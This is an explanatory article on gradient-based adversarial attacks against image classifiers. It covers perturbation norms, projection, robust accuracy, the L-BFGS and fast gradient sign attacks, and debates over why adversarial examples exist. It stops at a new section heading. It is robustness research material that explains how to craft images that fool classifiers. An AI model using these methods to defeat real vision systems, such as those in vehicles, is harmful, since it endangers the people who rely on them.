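# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers, and how to write them in TensorFlow and Keras

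## Classifiers, gradients and the size of a perturbation

A gradient-based adversarial attack changes an image very slightly so that an image classifier gives it a wrong label. Because a neural network is a differentiable function, anyone with a copy of the network can compute how its output would respond to a small change in each pixel. They can then change all the pixels in the directions that most reduce the network's confidence in the correct label. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is the perturbation. In *Adversarial Robustness*, a conference tutorial, Mądry and Kolter show a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After they add a pattern of computed noise, multiplied by 0.005, the classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence.

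Researchers have studied the effect in deep networks since 2013. One motive is security. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that an attacker could cause to take unwanted actions. Researchers also usually measure a classifier's robustness by attacking it. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library from Google, and Keras, a higher-level interface for building networks, compute the derivatives automatically, so a basic attack takes only a few lines of code.

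### Images, logits and loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image h pixels high and w pixels wide is a vector x of hw intensities. A colour image has 3hw intensities, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Carlini and Wagner scale each intensity to between 0 and 1, and most later work does the same.

The research repeatedly uses three collections of labelled images. MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. The course slides *Attacking Neural Networks* describe CIFAR-10 as colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values) in ten classes of vehicles and animals. ImageNet is a far larger set of photographs, and its 2013 challenge version has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Classifiers commonly take ImageNet photographs as colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

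The classifier is a function of the image x and of its weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, the logits z_1 to z_m, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The probabilities sum to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

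Training also needs a measure of how wrong an answer is. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. When the loss is below log 2 (0.69), the correct class has more than half the probability, so the predicted label must be right. When the loss is above log m (2.30 for ten classes), the correct class has less than an even share, so some other class must have a higher probability. Between these values, the predicted label may be right or wrong. An attack that raises the loss uses it as a proxy for a wrong label, so the attacker has to check the label separately.

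### The gradient with respect to the image

The loss depends on both the weights θ and the image x, and one can differentiate it with respect to either. Training uses ∂L/∂θ, which an optimiser computes on a batch of labelled images before shifting the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses ∂L/∂x. In the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018) write the two as near-identical problems. Training minimises loss(θ, x, y) over θ, and an attack maximises loss(θ, x + δ, y) over a perturbation δ from some permitted set. Backpropagation computes both gradients by applying the chain rule from the last layer towards the first, and for an attack it continues as far as the input.

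The input gradient has one entry for every value in the image. For cross-entropy it is

∂L/∂x = Σ_j (p_j − 1[j = y]) ∂z_j/∂x

where 1[j = y] equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. To first order, raising the loss therefore means pushing the correct logit down and the others up, with most weight on the wrong classes that already have the highest probabilities. The formula also contains a trap. When the classifier is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1, every factor p_j − 1[j = y] is close to 0, and the gradient nearly vanishes, even if an adversarial example lies close by. Cross-entropy is not the only choice of loss. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, attacked the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one, on the ground that logits behave more linearly than probabilities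 and are easier to optimise.

Near the original image, the gradient g gives a linear approximation of the loss:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

The sign of g_i gives the direction in which changing value i raises the loss, and the magnitude of g_i gives the rate at which the loss changes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used input gradients to visualise what a network had learned. They differentiated the logit of one class with respect to the pixels in a single backward pass, and used the largest magnitudes to identify the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. They also generated images of a class by starting from an all-zero image and, with the trained weights fixed, adjusting the pixels to raise the class score, under a penalty on the image's norm, until a recognisable rendering of the class appeared.

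An attack starts from a real photograph and may change it only very slightly. Keeping the change small also helps keep the gradient's linear approximation accurate, because a deep network is highly non-linear and the approximation holds only near the point where the gradient was computed. Attacks that take several steps compute a new gradient at each step.

### Targets and access

In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) consider an adversarial example meaningful only if the classifier gives the original image its correct label y. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label t. With cross-entropy, the untargeted attack raises −log p_y and the targeted attack lowers −log p_t.

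Carlini and Wagner worked only on targeted attacks, which they consider more powerful than untargeted ones. To get an untargeted result, one can run a targeted attack against every wrong class and keep the successful example closest to the original image. This takes more computation than a direct untargeted attack but is often more accurate. The difficulty depends on the target class t, so they reported results for a random wrong class, the easiest and the hardest. On ImageNet, they approximated the easiest and hardest cases from a sample of 100 classes.

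All this assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can therefore backpropagate through it. Carlini and Wagner argue that this assumption is conservative and realistic, because earlier work had shown that an attacker without such access can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting image against the original.

### Two optimisation problems

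A fixed-budget attack sets a limit ε, the budget, in advance and raises the loss as far as it can within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i

A minimum-norm attack has no preset limit. Its goal is the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i

Here ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of δ. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, treats fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks as different compromises between two conflicting goals. Making the classifier confidently wrong favours large perturbations, while shrinking the perturbation leaves the classifier only barely wrong. For a fixed-budget attack, researchers report the share of images on which it succeeds at a given ε. For a minimum-norm attack, they report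 the mean or median size of the perturbations. The median is the budget at which half the attacks succeed.

Minimum-norm and fixed-budget results can be converted into each other, within limits. *σ-zero* (2024) includes a minimum-norm attack in a fixed-budget comparison by discarding every perturbation above the budget. Conversely, one can rerun a fixed-budget attack at different values of ε to approximate the smallest value at which it succeeds.

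The fixed-budget problem is also part of a defence. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines robust training as choosing θ to minimise the average over the data of max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y). The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made against its current weights.

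### Four ways to measure a perturbation

Most papers measure δ with an ℓp norm, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ_i |δ_i|^p)^(1/p), and the choice of p determines which kinds of changes an attacker may make.

As p approaches infinity, the formula tends to the largest single change, which is the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value in the image change by up to 8 of the 255 grey levels. This typically produces a faint texture over the whole picture.

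The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, so an ℓ2 budget limits the combined change across all pixels. On a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to change all 3,072 values by 2.3 levels each, or to change one value by half its full range and leave the rest alone. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. With an ℓ1 budget of 12, an attacker could change twelve values from their minimum to their maximum, or all 3,072 by just under one level each.

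The ℓ0 "norm" counts the changed values, regardless of how much each one changes. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling δ leaves the count the same. Its budget is a whole number k. Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead of values, so a pixel counts once even if all three of its colour values change, and a budget of k pixels allows up to 3k changed values. Cinà and colleagues observe that perturbations go from sparse to increasingly dense in the order ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞.

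Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. If each of n values moves by ε, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of ε√n. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 thus allows an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.74 on a 32 by 32 colour image and up to about 12.2 on a 224 by 224 one, seven times as much. But an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 does not guarantee that a perturbation stays within the ℓ∞ budget. It allows one pixel to go from black to white, a change of length √3 ≈ 1.73 that far exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these norms perfectly tracks what people notice.

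### Projection and the box constraint

A gradient step can carry δ outside the budget, and a fixed-budget attack then has to bring it back. Projection does this by replacing δ with the nearest permitted point in Euclidean distance. For an ℓ∞ budget, that amounts to clipping each coordinate separately:

δ_i ← min(ε, max(−ε, δ_i))

For an ℓ2 budget, it amounts to shrinking the whole vector if it is too long (a zero vector needs no change):

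δ ← δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)

For an image of three values with δ = (0.05, −0.02, 0.01) and ε = 0.03, the ℓ∞ projection gives (0.03, −0.02, 0.01). It reduces only the first entry, which was over the limit, so the direction of the perturbation changes. The ℓ2 length of δ is 0.055, so the ℓ2 projection multiplies every entry by 0.55 and gives roughly (0.027, −0.011, 0.005), which has the same direction as δ.

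The altered image must also satisfy the box constraint, which requires every value of x + δ to stay between 0 and 1. Adding 8/255 to a value of 0.99, for example, gives about 1.02, which is outside this range. Attacks usually enforce the constraint with a further clip. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the two clips combine into a single clip to the interval from max(0, x_i − ε) to min(1, x_i + ε), and the result is still the nearest permitted point. Under an ℓ2 budget, rescaling and then clipping always gives a permitted image, because the clip only moves values back towards the original. However, it may not necessarily give the nearest one, and it can leave part of the budget unused.

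### Pixel scales

The same numerical perturbation budget can represent different perturbations, because authors and code libraries store pixels on different scales. Carlini and Wagner measure distances on a scale from 0 to 1. Uesato and colleagues use 0 to 255, so their budgets of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for ImageNet correspond to 8/255 and 2/255 on the 0 to 1 scale. The example code in AI Village's *Gradient Attacks* uses CIFAR images with pixel values from −1 to 1, so its box constraint clips to that range. On a scale from a to b, a budget of ε equals 255·ε/(b − a) grey levels.

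| Budget as stated | Pixel scale | Grey levels | Same budget on the 0 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0 to 1 | 8 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0 to 255 | 8 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 25.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | −1 to 1 | 12.75 | 0.05 |

A budget of 0.1 therefore allows twice as large a change to the image on the 0 to 1 scale as on the −1 to 1 scale. The conversion also matters in code, because Doldo and colleagues measure ε on the preprocessed image, and some preprocessing divides each colour channel by a different constant. Where no scale is given, ε refers to pixel values from 0 to 1.

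### Robust accuracy, and what a failed attack leaves open

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still labels correctly after a stated attack at a stated budget. Papers often report an attack success rate instead, and its definition varies. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and 450 of those are still labelled correctly after an attack. Its robust accuracy is 45%. Measured over only the 900 images that were labelled correctly at the start, the attack's success rate is 50%. Cinà and colleagues define robust accuracy as one minus the success rate, with robust accuracy equal to clean accuracy at ε = 0. Their definition counts the 100 images that were mislabelled from the start as successes at distance zero, so the success rate is 55%.

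A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of images that it labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. According to *RobustBlack* (2024), computing this share exactly for ℓp budgets is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so every known exact method becomes impractically slow in the worst cases. An attack tests only some of the permitted perturbations. If it finds an adversarial example, anyone can run the classifier and confirm the wrong label. If it finds none, one may still exist, as *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

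The bound can be very loose. Uesato and colleagues re-tested published defences with stronger attacks and found adversarial examples that the original evaluations had missed. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to below 10% for one CIFAR-10 defence, and from 75% to 0% for an ImageNet defence. They describe such models as having "obscurity", a gap between the model's true worst-case loss and the loss that a particular attack reaches.

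*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) shows how to close the gap completely for some networks. The method works on networks built from piecewise-linear layers, as many are. The most common piecewise-linear unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Within a given budget, many ReLUs are always on or always off, so the solver can treat them as linear functions. Each remaining ReLU gets a binary variable, and the solver searches all the combinations until it finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. On one MNIST classifier, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, it found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none within that budget. Across robustly trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack.

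The search can take too long on harder cases, and Tjeng and colleagues normally stopped it after 1,200 seconds per image. Faster methods of proof use an outer approximation of the network's possible outputs, so they certify only some of the images that are safe, and their certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the true figure lies between the two. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both measurements, using a standard battery of attacks called AutoAttack for the upper bound. Accuracy under attack was higher than certified accuracy at every perturbation budget in its experiments.

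## The first attacks, 2013 to 2014: L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method

Researchers were attacking other classifiers years before they attacked deep image networks. The timeline in Goodfellow's (2016) slides for a Berkeley course begins in 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled a spam filter, and includes a 2013 attack on neural networks by Biggio and colleagues. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, then used a slow numerical search to find changes to ImageNet photographs that were too small to notice but fooled classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single gradient step. They argued that the step works because neural networks behave too much like linear functions, a claim that later work has disputed.

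### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues worked on the targeted form of the minimum-norm problem, measured in the ℓ2 norm. The altered image had to receive a chosen wrong label t, so the condition on the label became label(x + δ) = t. A gradient method cannot handle this condition directly, because the label stays constant over whole regions of image space and then jumps. They therefore replaced it with a loss term:

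minimise c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t) over δ, subject to 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i

The loss L(x + δ, t) is small when the classifier is confident in class t, and the constant c > 0 sets how much weight to give to keeping the perturbation small. If c is very large, the best δ is close to zero and the label does not change. If c is very small, the classifier becomes confident in class t, but the perturbation is larger than necessary. A line search solves the problem for different values of c to find the one at which the attack only just succeeds.

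With the formula as printed, that point is the largest c that still produces the label t. Szegedy and colleagues write that they looked for the minimum c, and Akhtar and Mian's 2018 survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, repeats this. A minimum would make sense if c multiplied the loss instead of the norm.

For each value of c, Szegedy and colleagues minimised the expression with box-constrained L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), a general-purpose optimiser. Plain gradient descent uses only the gradient at the current point, while L-BFGS also compares the gradients at its last few positions to estimate the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes. It uses this estimate to choose the direction and length of the next step. A full table of curvatures for an image of 150,528 values would have about 23 billion entries, so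 L-BFGS stores only a few recent steps. The box constraint keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

This procedure would find the smallest perturbation exactly if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not, so the search can return a larger one. It is also slow, because every step requires at least one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the line search repeats the whole minimisation for each c.

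### What the search found

For every network and image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per value, √(Σ_i δ_i² / n), where n is the number of values in the image. On AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, the average distortion over 64 randomly chosen examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 grey levels. The altered photographs in their illustration all received the label "ostrich".

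"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compared L-BFGS perturbations with random noise on MNIST. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% accuracy. Adversarial perturbations with a distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. A network can thus tolerate heavy random noise and still fail under a much smaller change in an adversarial direction.

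They also measured the average distortion needed to reduce several MNIST classifiers to 0% accuracy on the training images. Three of these were linear softmax classifiers, which have no hidden layers and compute each logit as a weighted sum of the pixels. The three differed only in weight decay, a penalty λ on large weights during training.

| MNIST classifier | Ordinary test error | Average distortion for 0% accuracy |
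|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Softmax on a 400-unit autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Stronger weight decay made the linear classifier harder to fool but less accurate. The two networks with hidden layers were much more accurate than the weakly regularised linear classifier, yet about as easy to fool. Some of the digits altered to fool one classifier also fooled others.

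To see where the instability might come from, Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet could stretch the difference between two inputs. The bounds for its eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is almost 800,000. A small product would have ruled out adversarial examples at small distances. This one allows them but does not prove that they exist, because the network may not stretch any actual pair of images that far.

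### One gradient step

Goodfellow and colleagues avoided the search by using the linear approximation of the loss, in which a perturbation δ raises the loss by Σ_i g_i δ_i. The task is then to make this sum as large as possible. An ℓ∞ budget lets each δ_i take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others are, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. If g_i is positive, the best choice is ε, and if g_i is negative, it is −ε. Together these choices give the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

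δ = ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y))

If g_i is zero, changing the i-th input value has no first-order effect on the loss, and the attack leaves that value unchanged because sign(0) = 0. The predicted rise in the loss is ε Σ_i |g_i|, or ε‖g‖₁. The attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

The original formula does not include the box constraint. Clipping the altered image to the valid range afterwards still solves the linearised problem, because each pixel value moves as far as it can in the direction that increases the loss.

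For logistic regression with two classes, the fast gradient sign method finds the best perturbation exactly. The loss depends on the image only through the score w·x + b and always rises as the score moves towards the wrong class, so the perturbation that shifts the score furthest in that direction also raises the loss most. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the sign step only approximates the best perturbation.

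### The same step under other norms

Other budgets lead to different steps. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solved the linearised problem for a general ℓp norm:

δ_i = ε · sign(g_i) · (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p − 1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Hölder's inequality limits Σ_i g_i δ_i to at most ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p. This step reaches that limit, so no permitted perturbation can make the sum larger.

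For p = 2, the step is ε · g / ‖g‖₂, which points along the gradient itself. As p approaches infinity, the exponent goes to zero and only the signs remain, which gives FGSM. As p approaches 1, the whole budget goes to the value with the largest |g_i|. Lyu and colleagues' printed formula for this case leaves out the absolute value and the sign, so it would miss a large negative entry. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) includes both, and shows that if several entries tie for the largest magnitude, any division of the budget among them is equally good.

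A gradient of (2, −3, 6) and a budget of 0.07 give round numbers:

| Budget of 0.07 in | Perturbation | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.07, −0.07, 0.07) | 0.77 |
| ℓ2 | (0.02, −0.03, 0.06) | 0.49 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 0, 0.07) | 0.42 |

The ℓ1 answer stops working once the budget exceeds the amount a pixel value can change. With an ℓ1 budget of 12, the formula would change a single value by 12, but no value can change by more than 1. The best valid step moves the value with the largest |g_i| to 0 or 1, whichever raises the loss, then does the same with the next largest, until the budget is used up.

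The names of these variants can be misleading. According to Akhtar and Mian, Kurakin and colleagues used "Fast Gradient L2" for the ℓ2 step and "Fast Gradient L∞" for a step that divides the gradient by its largest entry in absolute value. The second step stays within an ℓ∞ budget but does not use all of it. In the example, it would give (0.023, −0.035, 0.07) and a predicted rise of 0.57, compared with 0.77 for the sign step.

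Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, compared the ℓ2 and sign steps on an MNIST network with 99.1% validation accuracy. At equal ℓ2 lengths, up to 4.0, the ℓ2 step reduced accuracy significantly more. This agrees with the derivation, because the sign step moves pixels with tiny gradients as far as pixels with large ones, which uses up ℓ2 length on pixels that have little effect on the loss. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so moving one pixel doesn't restrict the others, and under equal ℓ∞ limits the sign step increases the linear approximation of the loss more than the ℓ2 step does.

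A targeted step lowers the loss for the chosen class t, so its sign is reversed:

δ = −ε · sign(∇_x L(x, t))

Akhtar and Mian describe a version by Kurakin and colleagues that sets t to the class the network considers least likely. A random target also works but may produce a less interesting error, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another.

### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear score w·x, where w holds one weight per input value, to explain why such small changes can have a large effect. Adding ε · sign(w) to the input changes each pixel value by at most ε and raises the score by ε Σ_i |w_i|. If there are n input values and the weights have an average magnitude of m, the rise is εmn, so it grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed.

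Suppose an ImageNet photograph has n = 150,528 values, every weight has magnitude m = 0.01, and ε is one grey level, 1/255. Shifting each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn, or about 5.9. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only εm√n, or about 0.015. Matching the signs is therefore √n, or about 388, times as effective as random changes of the same size.

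The same calculation helps explain the MNIST noise experiment. For a linear score with 784 inputs and weights of equal size m, a perturbation in the worst direction with a distortion of 0.06 shifts the score by 0.06 × 784 × m, or 47m. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is far larger, but it typically shifts the score by only √784 × m, or 28m.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the original score w·x also grows with the number of inputs. If the distributions of pixels and weights stay the same, so does the ratio between the perturbation's effect and the score. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and again at 200 by 200, with some noise added. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an ℓ2 length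 of 4.6 on the small images and about 31 on the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

The comparison with random noise holds for any linear score, so the experiment does not undermine it. But enlarging a digit spreads the evidence for its class over more pixels, so the original score rises along with the amount by which an attacker can shift it. A shift of 5.9 changes the label only if the score was less than 5.9 from the boundary, and the number of inputs alone does not determine that distance.

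### First results with FGSM

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on several kinds of classifier. Their maxout networks consist of units that output the largest of several linear functions.

| Data and classifier | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear softmax | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 0.1 (preprocessed scale) | 87.15% | 96.6% |
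| MNIST 3s and 7s, logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | not given |

The logistic regression had an error rate of 1.6% without the attack. The attack's perturbation is the sign pattern of the model's weights, added to every digit of one class and subtracted from every digit of the other.

On MNIST, the budget of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, which is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels essentially mean "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the altered digits easily. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it is about a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the pixel range.

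The attack on ImageNet was much subtler. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 to change the label that GoogLeNet, a deep convolutional network, gave to a photograph of a panda. This ε is the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers, or about 1/255 (0.004) on the 0 to 1 scale. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* gives the new label as "gibbon" and notes that the attack changes the 32-bit numbers fed to the network but not the picture's 8-bit representation. Saving the altered panda as an ordinary 8-bit file would therefore remove the perturbation. The example shows how sensitive the network is, but an attacker who can only supply image files could not use it as it stands.

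A single panda image is also little evidence of how often FGSM succeeds on ImageNet. Akhtar and Mian report that Kurakin and colleagues later found a top-1 error rate, the share of images where the network's first choice is wrong, of about 63% to 69% for ε from 2 to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. Increasing ε sixteenfold thus made little difference, evidently because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to how the loss changes over longer distances. In a linear softmax classifier, the loss would keep rising along the FGSM direction, and the error rate would approach 100% as ε grows.

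### Is linearity the cause?

Szegedy and colleagues had instead proposed that adversarial examples might lie in pockets so improbable that a test set almost never includes an image from one, yet so densely spread that almost every image is near one. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which occur arbitrarily close to every real number although a randomly chosen real number is almost never rational. Tanay and Griffin objected that the comparison does not explain why training would produce such a strange arrangement.

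Goodfellow and colleagues argued against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny, isolated pockets. They moved one MNIST image, a 4, along its FGSM direction. A maxout network's logits changed almost linearly with ε, and the network misclassified the image over a wide, continuous range of values. The experiment covers only one image and one network, but its result is hard to reconcile with isolated pockets.

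Goodfellow et al. argued that designers make networks nearly linear to make them easy to train. ReLU and maxout units are built from linear pieces, and designers tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly where the sigmoid is almost straight. A method derived for linear models should then work on deep networks too, and FGSM did. To further support their argument, they tested a shallow radial basis function network, whose units respond strongly only near a stored point. It still misclassified 55.4% of the MNIST adversarial examples at ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network.

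They also tested two rival explanations. The first was that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, in which case averaging several networks should remove them. But an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it used the gradient of only one member. The second was that classifiers never learn what real digits look like, in which case a generative model, which learns the distribution of the images as well as their labels, should resist the attack. The one they tried had an error rate of 0.88% on unaltered images and 97.5% under attack. They acknowledged that some other form of generative training might still help.

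These results are stronger evidence against the rival explanations than for linearity. FGSM succeeds whenever a step in the direction of the gradient's signs produces a wrong label, whether or not the loss rises linearly along that step.

### Linear classifiers without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin showed that linearity alone is not enough to give a classifier adversarial examples. Their demonstration, which they admitted was artificial, used two classes of 100 by 100 images. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and near 1 on the right. Following its gradient turned the black half grey and then white, so by the time the label changed, a person would also have seen a different class.

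They also argued that the linear classifiers in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments have a milder problem than deep networks. To fool a linear classifier on 3s and 7s, an attacker has to add a visible pattern that resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas faint, fine-grained changes that look like noise fool GoogLeNet. But these two cases differ in data as well as model. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, where every classifier worked on MNIST, fooling the weakly regularised linear classifier took an average distortion of 0.062, and fooling the networks with two hidden layers took 0.058 and 0.065. At least part of the difference between the digits and the panda must therefore come from something other than depth.

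Tanay and Griffin's explanation is that natural images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible images. A classifier's boundary has to cross this surface in the right place, but training does little to determine the angle at which it crosses. Suppose two classes lie on a horizontal line, centred at −1 and 1, and the boundary is a straight line through 0. If the boundary is vertical, the centre of each class is a distance of 1 from it. If the boundary makes an angle of only 5 degrees with the data, it still separates the two classes, but the distance falls to sin 5°, or about 0.09. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) also notes that the smaller the angle between the boundary and the data, the smaller the perturbation needed.

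In this account, a boundary can tilt along directions in which the training images hardly vary, with little effect on accuracy. Tanay and Griffin found that strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, limited the tilt in linear classifiers, while weak regularisation let the classifier overfit and produced the strongest adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues' three linear classifiers fit this pattern. With stronger weight decay, the distortion needed rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but the ordinary test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%. Tanay and Griffin's mathematical analysis covers only linear classifiers, and they call their picture of a curved boundary near the data a severe oversimplification.

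### Measuring linearity along the attack

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity assumption on deep networks. A ReLU network is exactly linear, apart from a constant, in any region where no ReLU switches on or off. Their algorithm, ExactLine, follows the straight line between two images and finds every point where one linear piece ends and the next begins. If a network were linear between an image and its FGSM version, the whole line between them would lie within one piece.

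The FGSM line crossed many linear pieces. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur also counted the pieces along that line and along a random line of the same length. For normally trained networks, the median ratio of the FGSM count to the random count was 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10. These networks were therefore less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one.

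Many pieces could still form a nearly straight path if the slope barely changed between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each later piece, weighted by the length of the piece. The average error was above 250%, so the original gradient was a poor approximation for the rest of the path. Images whose initial gradient is close to zero can inflate an average of relative errors, but the result is still strong evidence that the network is not approximately linear over the whole step.

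Their comparison with robustly trained networks also counts against the linearity explanation. If too much linearity made networks vulnerable, robust networks should be less linear. But along the FGSM direction, normal networks had a median of about three times as many linear pieces as networks trained with DiffAI, a method that optimises a provable bound on the loss. Compared with networks adversarially trained using a multi-step attack, normal networks had 1.48 times as many pieces on CIFAR-10 but 0.88 times as many on MNIST, where the adversarially trained network was less linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether greater linearity makes a network robust or merely accompanies robustness.

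A weaker version of the linear explanation is still consistent with these measurements. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a perturbation needs only a positive inner product with the gradient and a large enough ε. The gradient can therefore vary a great deal along the path and still give a direction in which many small effects mostly add up.

### Perturbations that carry meaning

Lyu and colleagues suggested another explanation, that classifiers are much more sensitive than people to slight but meaningful changes in an image. When they magnified ℓ2 gradient perturbations on MNIST by a factor of ten, they found recognisable changes to some digits. Part of a 2 disappeared and left a 7, a 3 grew towards an 8, and a 6 turned into a 5.

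Ilyas and colleagues developed a related idea in 2019, which they called non-robust features. These are patterns that help to predict the correct label in ordinary photographs, but that a very small perturbation can reverse. They tested this by altering training images slightly towards a wrong class, relabelling them as that class and training a new network on them. The new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance, even though its training labels looked wrong to a person. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns useful for classifying ordinary images.

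This explains why an attack can find a small change that matters to the classifier but not to a person, and it does not require the network to be linear. It also differs from boundary tilting on whether robustness reduces accuracy. If the sensitive directions come from overfitting, better regularisation should remove them without harming accuracy. But if they are useful features, a classifier that ignores them loses some of the information that made it accurate. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) lists later experiments that support the linear hypothesis, as well as Tanay and Griffin's objections, and finds no universally accepted explanation.

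## Searching for the smallest perturbation, 2015 to 2016

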